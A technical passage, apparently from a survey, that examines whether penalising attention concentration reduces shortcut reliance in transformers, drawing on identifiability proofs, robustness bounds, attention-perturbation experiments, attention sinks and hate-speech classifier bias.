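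In practice, transformers heavily mix information from different tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, passed 408 pairs of sentences through BERT and used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the vector at each position. The median share of the token originally at that position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. Their method measures the response to small changes in the input, so the shares do not measure the effect of removing a token.

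A connection that bypasses attention has a similar effect. Suppose equal attention contributes 0.22 times each channel, and a bypass adds 0.54 times the shortcut. The totals are again 0.76 for the shortcut and 0.22 for any other channel. In sensor networks such as *SPECTRA*, which add the attention output to the original features, every sensor has such a bypass. In a text classifier that reads one special position, the bypass around the first layer carries only that position's own vector, which contains no word. From the second layer on, it also carries whatever information the position has already collected.

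A channel can also affect the output by changing the weights of other channels. Suppose there are three channels, and the shortcut channel has a value of zero while the other two have constant values of +10 and −10. When the shortcut input is +1, the layer gives the constant channels weights of 0.383 and 0.283, and when it is −1, the two weights swap. The shortcut's own weight stays at 0.333. The output therefore equals the shortcut input, even though the shortcut channel adds nothing to the sum and entropy stays at 99.3% of its maximum.

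In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020), Bai, Liang and colleagues produced this behaviour in a film-review classifier and called it a combinatorial shortcut. The query came from the whole review, but attention could fall only on the first five words and on four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", present in every review. With simple pooling, 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews fell on "A". In negative reviews, 0.1% fell on "A" and 93.5% on the four tokens together. The later network could therefore predict the class from the pattern of weights. The word vectors were frozen, so the tokens could not acquire a meaning in training, though "A" already lay slightly closer to "good" than to "bad". As one remedy, Bai and colleagues propose training the later network with random attention weights, freezing it, and only then training the attention layer.

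Finally, a shortcut may occupy several channels. If nine of ten sensors pick up the same misleading signal, equal attention gives that signal 90% of the weight. Each copy has only a small influence, so intervening on one channel at a time would not reveal the problem.

### Many sets of weights, one output

The rescaling changes the value vectors, but a layer's attention weights can often change while its values and output stay the same. For example, three channels might contribute 2, 1 and 0 to a two-class output before weighting. Putting all the weight on the middle channel gives an output of 1, and so does weighting the three equally. The attention weights in this case are not identifiable, meaning that the layer's output does not determine them uniquely.

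Brunner and colleagues proved more generally that the weights of a single attention head can change without changing its output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the dimension of the value vectors by more than one. In BERT that dimension is 64. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the head's output matrix is applied. Adding a row vector ã to the attention weights leaves the output the same if ãT = 0. The new weights are valid if the entries of ã sum to zero and no weight becomes negative. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so a small enough change in any direction won't make them negative. The more tokens there are above the threshold, the more directions the weights can change in without affecting the output.

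Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention* as a diagnostic. It removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. In BERT, it matched the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens, but the correlation weakened as texts grew longer. It also removed a peak that earlier researchers had seen on separator tokens in the middle layers. Effective attention can be negative, so its entropy is undefined. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

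The proof considers one input at a time and treats the attention weights as free numbers. A real layer computes them from keys and queries that it shares across all inputs. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts weights as unidentifiable only if that computation could produce the alternative weights. Fewer cases meet this stricter definition.

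The result means that a dispersion penalty can sometimes raise entropy without increasing the task loss or changing the predictions on the training data. The two sets of weights may still differ in other respects. In the three-channel case, if the weights do not change in response to a fault in the middle channel, the fault passes to the output in full under one-hot attention and at one third of its size under equal attention.

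### A guarantee that holds

Some limit on reliance does follow from dispersion if four conditions hold:

- Each value vector vⱼ depends only on channel j, and its length is at most B.
- The later network receives only the weighted sum h, so nothing bypasses attention.
- The later network has Lipschitz constant L, which means that its output moves by at most L times the distance that h moves. For the linear classifier u·h + b, L is the length of u.
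- Attention entropy is within δ of its maximum, log n, both before and after the change.

Changing channel i in any way then moves the output by at most

LB(2aᵢ + 2√(2δ))

where aᵢ is the channel's weight before the change.

To derive this, let primes mark quantities after the change. Only one value vector changes, but all the weights may change. The difference in the weighted sum is

h′ − h = aᵢ(vᵢ′ − vᵢ) + Σⱼ (aⱼ′ − aⱼ)vⱼ′

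Two vectors of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so the part that comes from the channel's own value has length at most 2aᵢB. The remaining sum is the steering effect, and its length is at most B Σⱼ |aⱼ′ − aⱼ|. Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum of absolute differences between two distributions p and q by √(2KL(p‖q)). Since KL(a‖U) = log n − H(a), both a and a′ are within √(2δ) of the uniform distribution, so they are within 2√(2δ) of each other. Multiplying by L gives the bound.

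The steering term can be nearly exact. In the example with constant values of ±10, δ is 0.0075, and the term allows the output to move by 2.45, while the output moves by 2.

The square root makes the bound loose unless δ is small. Pinsker's inequality implies that no weight exceeds 1/n + √(δ/2), so the bound can be written in terms of δ alone as LB(2/n + 3√(2δ)). But h is never longer than B, so the output cannot move by more than 2LB whatever the weights are. With ten channels, the bound in δ improves on that trivial limit only when δ is below 0.18 nats, which means entropy above about 92% of its maximum.

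A limit on the scores gives a firmer guarantee than a penalty on average entropy. If the scores for every possible input lie within a range R, then δ is at most R²/8 and the steering term shrinks to R, so the bound becomes LB(2aᵢ + R). (As the scores are scaled by a factor t from 0 to 1, the divergence from uniform grows at a rate of t times the variance of the unscaled scores, which is at most R²/4.) A developer can enforce the range by passing each score through a bounded function, so the guarantee holds even for a broken sensor. With ten channels and R = 0.2, no weight exceeds 0.12 and the output moves by at most 0.44LB, but the layer can hardly favor any channel over the others.

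### Why ordinary transformers fall outside it

Several of the conditions fail in a standard transformer. From the second layer on, value vectors depend on many tokens, and every attention layer has a bypass connection around it. Transformers usually normalise the vectors that enter a layer, but nothing in the design stops the value matrix and B from growing together, which is what makes the rescaling possible.

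The condition on the later network fails too, because that network contains more attention layers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. The intuition behind the proof starts from perfectly dispersed attention. A token whose vector is zero gives every token a score of zero, so its weights are equal and its output is the average of the inputs. If the other vectors lie far apart, a tiny change in this token makes the softmax saturate. With one-dimensional inputs and scores xᵢxₖ, the output's rate of change at that point is 1/n plus the variance of the inputs, which can be arbitrarily large. High entropy before a change therefore doesn't prevent a large change in the output, which is why the guarantee needs δ to hold afterwards as well. A penalty during training lowers concentration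 on the training examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights will stay dispersed when a sensor fails.

If the inputs are bounded, a Lipschitz constant exists, but it may be too large to be useful. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the known bounds on it grow with the length of the input sequence and the size of its vectors. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the constant grows with sequence length n, as √n in the worst case and at least as fast as n^(1/4) on real data.

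Dispersion does not always reduce sensitivity to small changes. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derived a local limit on sensitivity that depends on the attention weights. It uses the norm of the softmax's derivative matrix, diag(a) − aaᵀ, which measures how far the weights shift when the scores change a little. The norm is zero for one-hot attention and 1/n for n equal weights. It reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two channels share all the weight equally. In a layer with only two sensors, the weights therefore shift most easily when attention is equal, whereas weights of 0.78 and 0.22 give a norm of 0.34. Yudin and colleagues conclude that sufficiently concentrated attention has a stabilising effect, by which they mean stability under small disturbances of the scores. A layer with all its weight on the shortcut is stable in this sense,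 but its output still follows the shortcut's value when someone swaps it.

The closest published result to the guarantee is a lemma in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). It states that exchanging one symbol in an input of length n, other than the last, changes a transformer's final activation by at most a constant times 1/n. The constant depends on the parameter matrices, so the lemma describes a fixed network on ever longer inputs and gives little assurance for a short input, such as readings from four sensors. The paper uses the lemma to prove that a transformer's predictions of whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones fall to chance as strings grow longer, because the answer depends on every bit.

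### The two-channel example with a cap on values

The example meets all four conditions if its attention weights are fixed at one half and its values are capped. With a cap of about 0.859, the best least-squares fit puts both values at the cap and gives each channel a coefficient of about 0.43. Flipping the shortcut then changes the output by about 0.859, which equals the guarantee's limit when δ = 0.

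The output has the channels' shared sign when they agree and is zero when they disagree. The shortcut no longer outweighs the core channel, but it still affects the output. If a coin toss settles the ties, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% in training and rises from 5% to 45% in deployment, still well below the 85% that the core channel alone would give.

A tighter cap does not help, since it shrinks both coefficients equally and the ties remain. A looser cap soon makes the shortcut's coefficient the larger one again. At a cap of 1, the coefficients are 0.50 for the shortcut and 0.385 for the core channel, so the shortcut wins every disagreement. Because the cap and the equal weights treat all channels alike, adding a second copy of the shortcut would also make it win every disagreement, with two channels against one.

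### How much weight an entropy floor allows

Developers set a floor on attention entropy and rarely force the weights to be exactly equal. Such a floor only loosely limits the largest weight. Suppose that one of ten channels has half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally. The entropy is ½ log 2 + ½ log 18 = log 6, or 1.79 nats, which is 78% of the maximum of 2.30, and the effective number of channels is six.

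In general, if the largest weight is p, entropy is highest when the others are equal, and it is then

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(n − 1)

Solving for p gives the largest weight that each floor permits.

| Entropy floor, share of maximum | 4 channels | 10 channels | 10,000 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
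| 99% | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

With 10,000 patches, an entropy floor at 95% of the maximum still allows one patch to receive 800 times its equal share of the attention. With four sensors, a floor at 90% of the maximum allows one sensor to receive nearly as much attention as the other three combined. By contrast, capping the largest weight at c guarantees an entropy of at least log(1/c).

### The cost of dilution

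Low sensitivity to any single channel protects against a bad channel but also weakens the signal from a good one. Suppose one of n channels carries a signal of size θ and every channel has independent noise with standard deviation 1. Equal attention shrinks the signal to θ/n but the noise only to 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θ/√n.

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, calculated how averaging over all tokens affects classification. In their model, a positive example has the signal in a few randomly chosen tokens out of L, while a negative example is pure noise. For one informative token and balanced classes, the best averaging classifier has an error rate of Φ(−θ/(2√L)), where θ is the signal strength and Φ is the normal distribution function. A signal of θ = 5 gives an error of 11% with 4 tokens,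 40% with 100 and 49% with 10,000. For its error to approach zero as L grows, an averaging classifier needs a signal that grows faster than √L. Softmax attention needs a signal only slightly above √(2 log L), which is about the size of the largest noise value among L tokens. At 10,000 tokens, √L is 100 and √(2 log L) is about 4.3.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) makes the same point about step-by-step reasoning, where equal attention becomes diluted as irrelevant clauses accumulate.

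A moderate entropy floor lowers an informative channel's signal-to-noise ratio much less, but it also protects little against a shortcut, because either can still hold much of the weight. If an informative channel among ten takes half the weight, at 78% of maximum entropy, it keeps 95% of the signal-to-noise ratio it would have alone. It can keep 52% at a floor of 99%, and 32% under equal weights. The same percentages apply to a shortcut that holds the same weight.

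### Why training concentrates attention

A penalty also has to work against gradient descent, which in simple models pushes attention towards a single token. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) studies a layer in which only the query-like vector learns, while the classifier stays fixed. Under conditions that the paper sets out, the vector's direction approaches the one that separates a chosen token in each input from the other tokens by the widest margin. The vector also keeps growing, so in the limit the softmax puts all the weight on one token per input. The loss need not be convex, because the effect comes from the exponential in the softmax.

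*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) shows that if training converges in direction, attention selects the tokens that completely predict the label. The proof assumes that each sequence contains exactly one such token and that the rest are irrelevant. That token could be a core feature or a shortcut that perfectly predicts the label in the training data. The theorem does not cover a shortcut that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, or one that appears alongside a useful core feature in the same input.

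Neither result includes a dispersion penalty. When a penalty is added, the scores settle at a finite gap, as the balance d = s/λ indicates for the entropy penalty.

Barnfield and colleagues' analysis of training shows that the order of learning also matters. They start the query and the classifier at zero. After one gradient step, the query is still zero and attention is exactly uniform, but the classifier has begun to align with the signal. The query first moves at the second step. This proves one case of the sequence that *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* observed.

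In large language models, attention concentrates early in training. *$S^3$* (2026) measured attention entropy on ten fixed passages of mathematical reasoning in successive checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public training records. The entire decline in entropy occurred within about the first 2% of training steps. Attention may therefore already be concentrated if a developer adds a penalty after a long warm-up. How concentrated attention becomes also depends on the data. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found lower attention entropy in models trained on longer sequences.

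Attention can concentrate simply because the model is learning. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a small transformer learned a linear map row by row. When its loss on one row dropped to zero, entropy fell in the same stretch of training in the two heads that had learned that row's pattern. In a harder version, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it converged in under 1,000 when the experimenters raised the scores of the correct positions. A penalty that kept attention spread out would probably have delayed convergence further. However, *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that attention in the upper layers of language models can specialise too early, which harms pretraining. It also shows that for one of N tokens to have a weight of 1 − ε, the scores must span at least log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For a weight of 0.95,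 this is 5.1 with ten tokens and 12.2 with 10,000. Slowing the growth of the scores therefore delays concentration without any penalty on entropy.

### Equalising useful inputs without admitting the rest

Dilution arises because a dispersion penalty spreads weight over useless channels as well as useful ones. Raising the softmax temperature T has the same defect. The weights are proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so a large T evens them out and a small T concentrates them on the highest scores. Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues (2026) proved, in their *ASMIL* paper on classifying microscope slides, that no single temperature can always both equalise the high-scoring inputs and suppress the others.

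Their theorem takes h useful inputs with scores between τ and τ + γ, and other inputs with scores of −τ or less. Two demands then conflict:

- For the weights of the useful inputs to differ by a factor of at most κ, T must be at least γ/log κ.
- For each low-scoring input to have a weight of at most ε, T must be at most 2τ/(log(1/ε − 1) − log h).

The requirement on κ comes from the largest possible ratio between two useful inputs, exp(γ/T). The requirement on ε comes from the worst case for suppression, in which every useful input has the minimum score τ and one low-scoring input has −τ, so that its weight is 1/(h·exp(2τ/T) + 1). If the lower limit on T exceeds the upper one, no temperature works. (The theorem as stated in the main text has log(h/ε) in the upper limit, but the proof gives the expression above.)

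Ye and colleagues replace the exponential with the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which levels off at 1 for high scores, and divide by the sum:

aᵢ = σ(zᵢ)/Σⱼ σ(zⱼ)

The weights of the useful inputs then differ by a factor of at most 1 + exp(−τ), and each low-scoring input has a weight of at most exp(−τ)/h. For example, suppose one input scores 6, four score 2 and five score −2.

| Function | Input with score 6 | Each input with score 2 | Each input with score −2 |
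|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.930 | 0.017 | 0.0003 |
| Softmax, T = 2 | 0.612 | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Softmax, T = 32 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.092 |
| Normalised sigmoid | 0.195 | 0.172 | 0.023 |

For these ranges, the sigmoid keeps the ratio at or below 1.13 and the low weight at or below 0.027. Softmax can't meet both bounds at a single temperature, because it would need a temperature above 32 for the ratio and below about 2 for the low weight.

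The result depends on where the scores lie relative to zero. Adding a constant to every score leaves softmax weights the same but changes sigmoid weights, so a network using sigmoid has to learn to score useless inputs below zero. Barnfield and colleagues prove that sigmoid-like weights without normalisation need a signal on the scale of √L, as plain averaging does. In their model, noise scores are symmetric around zero, so half of the noise tokens score above it. The theorem in *ASMIL* rules out this problem by assumption.

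The flat part of the sigmoid also has almost no gradient. When Ye and colleagues used the sigmoid directly in the trained model, classification got worse, and when they let the network learn a mixture of sigmoid and softmax, softmax made up about 99% of the mixture. Their method therefore keeps softmax in the trained model and puts the sigmoid in an anchor, a copy of the attention module whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the trained ones. An extra loss term, KL(anchor weights‖model weights), pulls the model towards the anchor. Its gradient on each score is the model's weight minus the anchor's. This is the gradient of KL(U‖a) with the uniform distribution replaced by a target that varies with the input, so it stays large when the model's attention is almost one-hot and the anchor's is not.

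Ye and colleagues argue that an entropy penalty cannot provide such a target, because it ignores the content of the inputs. But the anchor's scores come from the model it is meant to correct. If only the shortcut has a high score, h is 1, and the normalised sigmoid gives the shortcut most of the weight when the other scores are low enough. If the shortcut and the core feature both have high scores, their weights become nearly equal, and their value vectors again determine which one controls the output.

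## Experiments that change a model's attention weights

In theory, a network can equalise its attention weights and still compute the same function, because its value vectors and earlier layers can compensate. Researchers have changed the attention weights of trained networks to test how much the output depends on them. Most wanted to know whether attention weights explain a prediction, but their experiments also show how much a dispersion penalty could change the output.

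### Shuffled and substituted weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models with one attention layer over the words of a text. A bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) first turned each word into a vector, so each vector could carry information from the whole text. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic, detecting diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

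The first experiment tested reliance by removing one word at a time and comparing the change in output with the word's attention weight. The average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and class, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When a simpler encoder processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.375 higher on average.

Next, they shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times for each text, without changing the word vectors. In many texts the typical change in output was small, even when one word had held most of the weight. For one negative film review, the median change in predicted probability was 0.006. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, for whom shuffling changed the output a great deal, probably because a few words in the summary are precise indicators of diabetes.

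Shuffling attention weights does not change their entropy, but it shows how complete dispersion would affect these trained classifiers. Averaged over all possible shuffles, every position has a weight of 1/n. The classifier computes a score that is linear in the weights, then converts it to a probability. Equal weights therefore give the average of the shuffled scores, and the predicted probability must lie between the lowest and highest shuffled ones. If no shuffle changes the output much, equalising the weights will not either.

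Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's original weights while changing its prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum, though positive diabetes cases were again an exception.

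### Zeroing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether removing the largest attention weights changes a model's prediction. Their models assigned questions from Yahoo Answers to ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The main architecture weights the words within each sentence and then the sentences within the document. Serrano and Smith set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

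Across the four datasets, neither removal changed the class in 84.2% to 89.6% of documents. In 7.6% to 12.2%, only removing the top sentence did. A larger weight therefore indicated more influence on average, but the model usually predicted the same class without its top sentence. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence on their own. If so, capping the largest weight would leave most predictions unchanged.

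They also removed positions in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between positions, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

The number of positions that had to be removed before the predicted class changed depended on the encoder. In models with a single attention layer over hundreds of words, the class often stayed the same with a recurrent encoder until most positions were gone, apparently because the encoder had copied the evidence into many positions. The class changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side. It changed sooner still with no encoder, and in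 that case removing positions in order of attention worked about as well as removing them in order of gradient, or better.

Removing a position from the attention layer is therefore not the same as removing a word from the text. A dispersion penalty may only spread attention over several copies of the same evidence if the model has a recurrent encoder. In models without an encoder, the penalty acts on the words themselves, but these models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

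### Models trained with uniform or altered attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. Such alternatives are easy to find for a single two-class prediction, especially when there are many weights to adjust, and an average IMDb review has 179. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models under different constraints, using the LSTM architecture and six of the two-class datasets.

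One version of the experiment fixed all attention weights at 1/n throughout training, where n is the number of words in the input. A dispersion penalty pushes the weights toward these same values when λ is very large. Another version replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, and used attention weights supplied from outside the model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

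| Dataset | Average words per text | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Separate words, uniform attention | Separate words, weights from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 36 | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |
| SST (film reviews) | 19 | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
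| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 |

Uniform attention lowered the LSTM's F1 by less than 0.01 on three datasets, but by 0.039 and 0.069 on the hospital summaries, which are far longer. This fits the theory of dilution, in which a few informative words get too little weight among thousands of others. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not measure reliance on individual words, so a small loss of F1 does not show that dispersion reduced it.

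The separate-word model nearly meets the conditions under which dispersion provably limits reliance, because each value depends on one word and has bounded size. On Diabetes, uniform attention reduced this model's score to 0.404, while the LSTM scored 0.706 with uniform attention. The LSTM probably avoided much of the drop by spreading evidence across positions, although it also has access to word order. Uniform attention therefore hurt performance most in the model where it most limits the effect of a single word.

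The last column supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's case against Jain and Wallace. The LSTM's learned weights helped a different model that processed each word without its context, so they carry information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a second LSTM to match the first's predictions while using different attention weights. Its loss was the distance between the two models' predictions minus a small multiple of the KL divergence between their attention weights. Like a dispersion penalty, the KL term depends only on attention weights, but it rewards attention that differs from the first model's rather than attention that is spread out. On the four datasets they tested, the second model's attention differed from the first's by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51, while its F1 stayed within 0.01 of the first's.

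They then gave the separate-word model the attention weights from an LSTM trained to attend differently. On IMDb, the LSTM had an F1 of 0.905, but the separate-word model scored only 0.700 with those weights. On SST, the scores were 0.815 and 0.592. The attention had stopped selecting useful words, and the rest of the LSTM had compensated. A dispersion penalty could have the same effect.

How far this generalises is uncertain. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that training the second model to copy the first, including its mistakes, severely limits the attention patterns it can find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the method did not produce different attention on question answering or on inference between sentences. Compensation may be easiest in text classification, where many words often support the same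 answer. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) also found that low attention on a word did not mean the model had stopped using it.

### Constant attention in pretrained transformers

The 2019 experiments used small networks with one or two attention layers. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which have 12 or 24 layers and many heads per layer. For every head, they averaged the attention weights over a collection of texts and used that average for every input. They kept the transformer's parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on its output.

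Replacing every head's attention in this way reduced scores by 8% on average and never by more than 20%. Replacing the half of the heads that depended least on the input had little effect. Models that initially performed better lost more.

These constant weights were far from uniform. In about 90% of heads, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% of heads put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start or end of a text. The experiment therefore shows that the models can often do without attention that adapts to the input, but it does not show that they can do without concentrated attention.

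The average loss of 8% also depends on how much attention contributes to each task. Hassid and colleagues tested two more versions of RoBERTa-base. In one, each token's weight fell with distance in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a generic way to spread attention. In the other, they set all the weights to zero, so tokens could not exchange information.

| Task | Learned attention | Constant average | Weights falling with distance | No attention |
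|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Attention raises the score on named entities from 0.57 to 0.92, and the constant average keeps about 90% of that gain. On inference between sentences, the constant average keeps only about a quarter of the gain. That task requires comparing particular words in two sentences, and the positions of those words vary between examples.

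The generic spread of attention was no better than no attention on most of the sentence-level tasks. This is evidence against forcing dispersion on a trained model, but weaker evidence against using a dispersion penalty during training, when the other parameters could adapt to more even weights.

### Measuring weight times value

A channel's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, so the weight alone can mislead. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the product instead. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and recorded each token's attention weight and the length of its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix.

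The separator tokens, which mark the ends of passages, received large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors tended to be shorter where their weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69 across heads and positions). The correlation was −0.34 for the token at the start, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Common words also contributed less in BERT, mainly because their vectors were shorter. Vector length rose with a word's rarity (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

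The product was also more informative than the attention weight in a German-to-English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, and then to the one with the largest product. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weight and 25.0% using the product.

In these models, value vectors already counteract attention weights when training without a penalty, so attention entropy can misrepresent how widely a head draws on its inputs. Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, while each of four words has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 1. The attention entropy is 0.78 nats, equivalent to about two equally weighted tokens. But the separator contributes 0.08 and each word contributes 0.05, which is almost an even spread over five tokens. A penalty that equalised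 the weights would quadruple each word's contribution, even though no single token had dominated the output.

The length of the product is also an incomplete measure of reliance, because two long vectors can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may ignore the direction in which a vector points.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives large attention weights from most other tokens, whatever the text is about. In language models, this is usually the first token. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks also occur in BERT, RoBERTa, vision transformers and models that combine images with text.

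*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes sinks to the rule that attention weights must sum to one. A head must assign all of its weight even when it uses little or no information from the other tokens. Weight assigned to a token whose value vector is near zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured how much sinks among the image patches of vision-language models contribute to the output. In models whose layers all have access to the whole input, these sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. Removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. Gemma-4 had the same attention pattern, but the sinks in its image patches had values of ordinary size and did affect the output. Some of its layers can attend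 only to a limited window, so they cannot reach the sink in the text. Two models can therefore have the same attention entropy even if sinks affect the output in only one of them.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that only sinks with long value vectors have much influence. Even a sink with a short vector may do more than absorb spare attention weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that a sink's value vector tends to point away from the combined value of the other tokens, so it partly cancels them. The output is therefore smallest when the sink has somewhat less than all the weight.

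Sinks are a problem for a dispersion penalty because they account for much of the concentration it penalizes. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9, a shortcut word 0.08, and two other words 0.01 each. The entropy penalty lowers the sink's score and raises the rest, with a gradient of size 0.171 on the shortcut and 0.042 on each of the other words. At first, then, the penalty strengthens the shortcut, both in absolute terms and relative to the other words. KL(U‖a) has a larger gradient on each of the other words (0.24) than on the shortcut (0.17), but it also increases the shortcut's contribution at first.

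A developer could leave sinks out of the penalty by dropping their weights and rescaling the rest to sum to one before computing the entropy. Excluding only the first token would not always be enough, because sinks can also appear later in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found them at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 in text processed by one 14-billion-parameter model. These tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, after which their key and value vectors became as short as those of the first token. The developer would therefore have to identify sinks from their value vectors in each layer, and keep in the penalty any that have real influence.

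### Tasks that require sparse attention

In many text classifiers, large changes in attention had little effect. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines tasks that require the right attention pattern, using Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct next token jumped between two successive checkpoints. The experimenters copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing its other parameters. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention pattern. In the repetition task, two of these heads had changed from attending almost uniformly to focusing on particular tokens.

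The study also trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on a few of the input bits. This is the task in which attention entropy fell in two heads as the model learned one of the rules. When an output depends on three of 16 bits, a head that divides its weight equally among those three has an entropy of log 3, which is 40% of the maximum. An entropy floor at 80% of the maximum would limit the three bits to about two thirds of the head's weight.

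A dispersion penalty could also interfere before attention becomes concentrated, because it pulls back any score that starts to stand out. At that stage, the task loss may still give only a weak signal about which positions matter.

The harm from a dispersion penalty would depend on the task. With 32 input bits, the models almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. Equal attention is the right pattern when all the bits matter, so a dispersion penalty might help there. The study included no models trained with such a penalty, so both the harm and the benefit are inferences.

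### Few of these experiments train with a dispersion penalty

Most of these studies test whether attention explains a prediction. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Hassid and colleagues changed the attention weights of models that had already learned their values. A penalty is applied during training, while the values are still changing, so these results can understate how well a network would adapt to dispersed attention. Kobayashi and colleagues and most of the work on sinks measured contributions in existing models.

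Of these experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform LSTM comes closest to a test of dispersion, since it learned with equal weights from the start. But they tested only this extreme case, on data from the same source as the training data. None of these experiments included a known shortcut whose relation to the label changed at test time. A direct test would train the same model with and without a dispersion penalty, then remove or swap the shortcut in the input and compare the errors. Some studies of fairness in text classifiers have come closer to this by changing attention entropy during training and measuring how the models treat particular groups.

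## Results on text classifiers

Classifiers that detect hate speech often treat the name of a group as evidence of hate. Researchers tend to collect training posts by searching for keywords, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" can occur in hateful posts far more often than in ordinary writing. A classifier trained on those posts may flag a sentence such as "As a Muslim woman, I agree". Here the input channels are tokens, the identity word is a shortcut, and the core feature is what the sentence says about the group.

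Attanasio and colleagues designed EAR for this problem and reported in 2022 that it reduced bias on three data sets. Their scores clearly show a reduction on only one of the three, and later tests on other data showed no consistent improvement.

### The 2022 experiments

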